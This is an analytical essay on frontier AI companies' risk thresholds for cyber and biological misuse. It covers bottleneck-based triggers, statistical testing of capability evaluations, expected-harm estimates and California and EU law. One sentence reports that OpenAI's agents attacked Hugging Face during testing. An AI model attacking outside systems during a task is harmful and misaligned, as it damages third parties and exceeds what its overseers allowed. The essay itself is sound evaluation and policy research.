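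How large an effect must be depends partly on how much risk is judged acceptable, and companies have said little about that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and Anthropic's was the highest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

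Low scores are partly to be expected in a young industry. The review assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, and it predates Anthropic's February 2026 policy. But its criticism applies directly to "meaningful" help at OpenAI and "sufficient" uplift at Google. If a trial found that a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 8%, two careful evaluators could accept the result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

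### What the law requires

California and the European Union have given these policies some legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria for managing risk.

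California's definition of a catastrophe is much broader than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack causing $5 billion in damage would meet California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for the two laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for its own decisions.

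Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. If OpenAI releases a Critical model without the safeguards it promised, regulators can compare what it did with what it wrote. They have much less to compare when a company sets no threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 policy, for example, had none for cyberattacks.

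## Should a threshold follow the last missing step?

Company thresholds differ so much that outsiders can hardly compare them. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which any company could replace with stricter ones of its own. To set these minimums, they had to decide how much weight to give bottlenecks. If nearly everyone still fails at one step, AI help with the other steps may add little danger. Waiting to require stronger safeguards until a model can supply the missing step would then avoid unnecessary restrictions, but it would leave little time to act if that step suddenly became easy.

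### Attempts, success and harm

Like the SaferAI study, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the product without it, summed over all types of attack.

One of their ten types is ransomware and network takeovers at large companies. Their illustrative figures are 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, or $100 billion in total. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they add 5,000 attempts that succeed 60% of the time, which adds $12 billion. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion, which their total leaves out.

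They estimate that the model would add $67.9 billion a year in harm across all ten types if anyone could use it. They chose most of the inputs themselves and adjusted them to fit an outside estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, which has a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. The dollar figures are therefore very rough, but the formula shows three ways AI can add harm. A threshold that follows the last missing step addresses only one of them, the chance of success.

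### The trigger for cyberattacks

A model reaches the lowest level of the cyber proposal when it completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, at a rate distinguishable from zero. The testers must fix the number of attempts in advance and allow 100 million tokens for each attempt. Higher levels cover finding flaws without human help and carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets.

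The lowest level tests the whole chain, so nobody has to work out which step is the bottleneck. A model that completes the chain has got past every step.

Anterola and colleagues use a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of success rates compatible with the results, to decide whether a rate is distinguishable from zero. The trigger fires if the bottom of the range is above zero, which happens whenever at least one attempt succeeds. One completion in ten attempts gives a range from 0.25% to 45%, which fires the trigger, and so would one in a thousand. The decision can therefore depend on a single lucky attempt, which they chose the rule to prevent.

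That is a minor fault, since one genuine completion does prove that the model can finish. The more dangerous error is to conclude that it can't finish because no attempt succeeded. Zero completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. A model that finishes 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time, and the trigger would not fire. It would be safer to treat the model as below the threshold only if the highest success rate compatible with the results is low enough. Getting that upper limit below 5% would take 72 attempts without a completion.

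Anterola and colleagues considered setting a minimum success rate, such as 5%, but thought a yes-or-no rule would be harder to dispute, since no model released before 2026 had completed the range. But a yes-or-no rule still requires choosing a number of attempts, which has much the same effect as choosing a rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of completing the range at least once in ten attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty.

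The trigger also fits poorly with the harm estimates. A model that never completes the range would still add an estimated $49.9 billion of harm a year, because nearly three quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes that don't require a long intrusion. By this calculation, a model could far exceed the $1 billion reference level for unacceptable harm without ever setting off the trigger. The calculation assumes that such a model helps with simple crimes as much as Mythos Preview does, so it probably overstates the problem for older models.

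Anterola and colleagues say that the trigger depends on the change from no completions to some, and would stay the same even if the dollar estimates changed. Errors in those estimates therefore don't affect it, but expected harm, which they call the basis of their method, doesn't determine where the lowest level is.

### A biological trigger without the evidence to use it

The biological proposal comes closer to following the last missing step. It divides the chain into six stages, whose barriers are informational, tacit, physical or institutional. Models already do so well on tests of the informational barriers that further gains reveal little. The proposal would therefore count uplift toward the trigger only at stages that still hold the chain back, where the barriers are mainly physical or tacit.

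As in SaferAI's study, experts would estimate AI's effect at each stage, and simulations would combine their estimates. The trigger would fire if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling of the chance of completing the chain, which means at least one simulation in ten would have to exceed that level. Wide disagreement among the experts would make the trigger more likely to fire, even if their average estimate stayed the same. This extra sensitivity is a reasonable precaution when nobody knows the true figure. However, the proposal also calls for statistically significant uplift at the limiting stages, which disagreement would make harder to establish.

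A doubling is also an odd measure of danger, because a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% would count but one from 20% to 35% would not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends measuring increases in risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Nobody can yet apply the biological trigger. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that is still hard enough for the best models, accepted by several organisations and broad enough to cover the whole chain. They also found no published set of expert estimates that covers every stage against a common baseline. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), an American policy research group, similarly said that uncertain data and the role of tacit knowledge make it hard to set credible baselines and track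 change.

Larger expert panels could supply the missing estimates but not confirm them. Researchers can compare estimates about cyberattacks with records of real ones, but modern records contain almost no sophisticated biological attacks.

### The case for waiting

Suppose an attack has four stages (the numbers are invented). A team using AI succeeds at each of the first three 90% of the time and at the last only 1% of the time, so it completes the attack about 0.7% of the time. Even if a better model made success at the first three stages certain, the team's overall success rate would rise only to 1%. If the company restricted the model because of its high scores on those three stages, every user would face the restrictions to prevent a rise of about 0.3 percentage points.

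This is a good argument for following the last step, provided four things are true:

- every stage is necessary;
- evaluators have correctly identified the weak stage;
- the weak stage stays weak until tests can show a change;
- gains at the other stages make little difference.

All four can be true of a particular attack at a particular time, but a company that uses the last missing step as its only trigger needs them to be true of every attack and attacker it worries about.

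### Other routes and other people

When a stage has several routes, one may stay hard while another becomes easy. In the example, suppose a second, independent route through the last stage begins to work 20% of the time. The team's chance of completing the chain rises from 0.7% to about 15%, but a test of the original route still gives 1%. Anterola and colleagues treat two of their six biological stages as having alternative routes, and say using a single low number for such a stage understates the risk. A trigger would have to cover every plausible route, including any the evaluators hadn't thought of.

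*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) examines attacks by individuals or very small groups. Luca Righetti, who helped lead the laboratory trial with novices, reports that many of the experts he interviewed described several imperfect layers of defence rather than a single decisive step. They thought no one technical barrier stops every attempt, and removing any one would not make every attempt succeed.

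The weak stage also depends on who is attempting the attack. Righetti assumes that about 20% of people with a relevant doctorate could already do the necessary laboratory work, compared with about 1% of science graduates. A test of whether AI can coach a novice through that work would not measure what AI adds for someone who already has the skill.

That addition could be large. Suppose a specialist succeeds 90% of the time at the last of four stages but only 10% of the time at each of the others. Working alone, the specialist completes the chain 0.09% of the time. With an AI system that raises success at each of the first three stages to 90%, the specialist completes it about 66% of the time. A company that looks only at the last stage will miss this increase, because the AI contributes nothing there.

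### Finding the weak stage

Evaluators may also choose the wrong stage. Anterola and colleagues took estimates for each stage of a ransomware attack from SaferAI's study of cyber risk. Multiplied together, these give an 8.4% chance of completing every stage, but Mythos Preview finished AISI's cyber range in 60% of its attempts. Anterola and colleagues treat both figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question.

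The range starts inside the network, but that explains little of the gap, because the product is still only about 14% without the stage for getting in. The bottlenecks also differ. The lowest borrowed estimate, 50%, is for running the attacker's code, while the main obstacles in the range study were moving between machines and getting data out. An evaluator who watched only the stage with the lowest estimate would have missed those obstacles.

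A correct choice can also go out of date. Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance from a weak stage "a monitored, time-limited assumption". They think the physical and tacit barriers in biology still limit attackers but are eroding faster than a fixed set of probabilities implies. Within months of Mythos Preview's announcement, exploit development may have stopped being the bottleneck for attackers with full access to the best models. A company that names one step in its policy and reviews the policy once a year could spend most of that year testing a step that no longer limits attackers.

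### When gains elsewhere matter

Gains at other stages make little difference only if those stages are already close to certain. Suppose AI raises the chance of success at each of three stages from 30% to 90%, while the last stays at 1%. The chance of completing the chain rises 27-fold, from 0.027% to 0.73%, even though the last stage still keeps it below 1%. With 10,000 attempts a year, the expected number of successes would rise from about three to 73.

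General-purpose models also tend to improve at several stages at once, because the stages require many of the same skills. If the success rate at each of the four stages rises from 50% to 70%, the last stage improves only 1.4-fold, but the chance of completing the chain rises almost fourfold, from 6% to 24%. A trigger that waited for the last stage to double would not fire. Murray and colleagues warn that an ability may seem acceptable when tested alone but become dangerous when combined with another.

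AI can also increase the number of attempts without improving any stage. At a 1% success rate, 1,000 attempts produce an average of ten successes and 20,000 produce 200. Anterola and colleagues point out that once AI can carry out attacks by itself, the number of attempts may depend more on the systems available than on how many people want to attack. A threshold based only on success rates would miss this increase in attempts.

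Righetti calculated how such changes interact. His model multiplies the number of people capable of an attack, the share who would try, the chance of causing an epidemic and the number of deaths an epidemic would cause. It gives about 2,000 expected deaths a year without further AI help. This average includes many years with no deaths.

| Change in the model | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
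| None | about 2,000 |
| Laboratory success among science graduates rises to 10% | under 10,000 |
| Share of science graduates who try rises to one in a million | under 33,000 |
| Both | over 100,000 |

The result for laboratory success alone supports waiting, because the other barriers limit its effect. The last row weakens this argument, since people may be more willing to try something that AI has made easier. Righetti considers this plausible, but the share of people who would try is among the least certain figures in his model.

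### How much warning a trigger gives

Even if the last step is the bottleneck, its success rate may jump with little warning. In this invented example, the success rate for each of the first three stages stays at 90% over three model releases, while the rate for the last goes from 1% to 2% and then to 30%. The final column gives the chance that at least one of ten attempts completes the chain.

| Release | Last stage | Whole chain | At least one completion in ten attempts |
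|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.7% | 7% |
| Second | 2% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Third | 30% | 22% | 92% |

Suppose the company's trigger fires when the last stage reaches 10%. It would not fire until the third release, after the jump. A trigger based on completing the whole chain would do little better, since the second model would probably finish none of its ten attempts.

The small rise before the jump is real but hard to detect. Researchers would need about 2,300 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 1% rate, which is more than a laboratory trial could run. Even if the company knew both rates exactly and assumed that the last stage would double again, it would expect 4% from the third model, not 30%.

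Jumps of this kind do happen. AISI's hardest range went from no completions by GPT-5.6 Sol to 12 in 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra.

A late trigger is still useful if the company tests the third model before releasing it, because the company can then delay the release. But if suitable safeguards take six months to build, the company has to wait that long or release the model without them, and its competitors may not wait. A company that can build its safeguards in a week needs much less warning. During any delay, someone could also steal the model, or it could cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

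### Earlier and graded triggers

A safety margin gives the company more time. If it wants safeguards in place before the last stage reaches a 10% success rate, and that rate can double while it builds them, it should start at 5%. In the example above, the last stage improved 15-fold between two releases, so the company would have to start at about 0.7%, which even the first model exceeds. A margin wide enough for sudden jumps can therefore mean building the safeguards before there is any sign of progress at the last stage.

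Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Koessler and colleagues describe this as choosing the ratio of false negatives (missed dangers) to false positives (unnecessary alarms). If early safeguards cost $20 million and going without them when they were needed would cost $1 billion, they are worth having when the chance of needing them is above 2%. The company would accept up to 49 unnecessary alarms to avoid one missed danger.

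Using several triggers can make false alarms less burdensome, because the early triggers can require less. Koessler and colleagues describe industries that use two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two limits, an operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Critics find the rule for the middle range vague.

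A company could apply the same idea to an attack chain.

| Evidence about a model | Response |
|---|---|
| High scores on the informational stages | Build safeguards and prepare trials with people |
| Progress at a limiting stage, or a new route through it | Restrict the riskiest uses and test more often |
| Completion of the whole chain, or a large gain for a human-AI team | Put full safeguards in place before wider release |

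In the invented example, the first response would have begun before the first release. The company would have had two releases' worth of time to prepare without restricting anyone. The middle level would have added little, because the change from 1% to 2% was too small to detect.

### Expected harm and whole teams

A threshold based on expected harm would account for more attempts, alternative routes and worse consequences, as well as higher success rates. Koessler and colleagues consider it better in principle than a capability threshold because it measures what people care about. But they think current risk estimates are too unreliable to settle decisions. They recommend using the estimates to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds.

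In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI substantially improves laboratory skills and the ability to plan an attack, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% interval for the higher figure runs from about 1,000 to 305,000. His 11 reviewers, who included biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters, gave somewhat lower central estimates with similarly wide ranges. They had read his reasoning before making their estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

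A rough estimate can settle a decision if its whole range is on one side of the limit. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion in harm a year, depending on the total cost of cybercrime. Even the low figure is well above their $1 billion reference level. Their estimates for access restricted to approved users are all below that level, but they depend on unsupported guesses about how many attackers the restrictions would exclude. These ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the total cost of cybercrime, so the true ranges are wider.

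Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages, so that no single assessor can easily steer the final result. This would help against deliberate bias, but the assessors might overlook how skills at different stages are linked.

Tests of whole human-AI teams avoid much of this guesswork, because researchers don't need to identify the last step in advance. If the teams include specialists, the tests can also detect whether a model supplies what a specialist lacks. Gupta and colleagues had separate panels of technical and operational experts score their participants' attack plans, both by stage and as a whole. If the stage scores multiplied to 5% but the experts gave the whole plan 20%, that would mean the experts had misjudged a stage or the stages were linked.

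Team tests are slow, and no one can safely test a complete biological attack. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes or written plans and rely on judgement for the rest. Team tests are therefore more useful as the periodic check that Righetti proposed than as a trigger for each release.

### The cost of acting early

An early trigger can impose burdens to prevent harm that would not have happened. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies focused more on whether a model could cause large-scale harm than on how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make thresholds too restrictive, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that policy should be based on more precise accounts of how AI leads to physical harm, and on realistic tests with proper controls. It recommends focusing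 on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models.

The 2025 laboratory trial gives some support to this view, because AI did not increase the share of novices who completed the core work. If companies had blocked most biology questions because their models scored highly on written tests, they would have denied help to many legitimate researchers without clear evidence of a benefit. Restricting cyber abilities can also slow the people who find and fix security flaws.

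This objection is much stronger against broad restrictions than against preparation. Righetti compares sensible safeguards to compulsory seat belts, which made driving safer without banning cars. He thinks the risks he models would justify specific measures, such as filters and controlled access, that preserve most of AI's value to science and medicine. A company can also build and test a filter, without turning it on for every user, rather than wait a year or more for a laboratory trial to show that it is needed.
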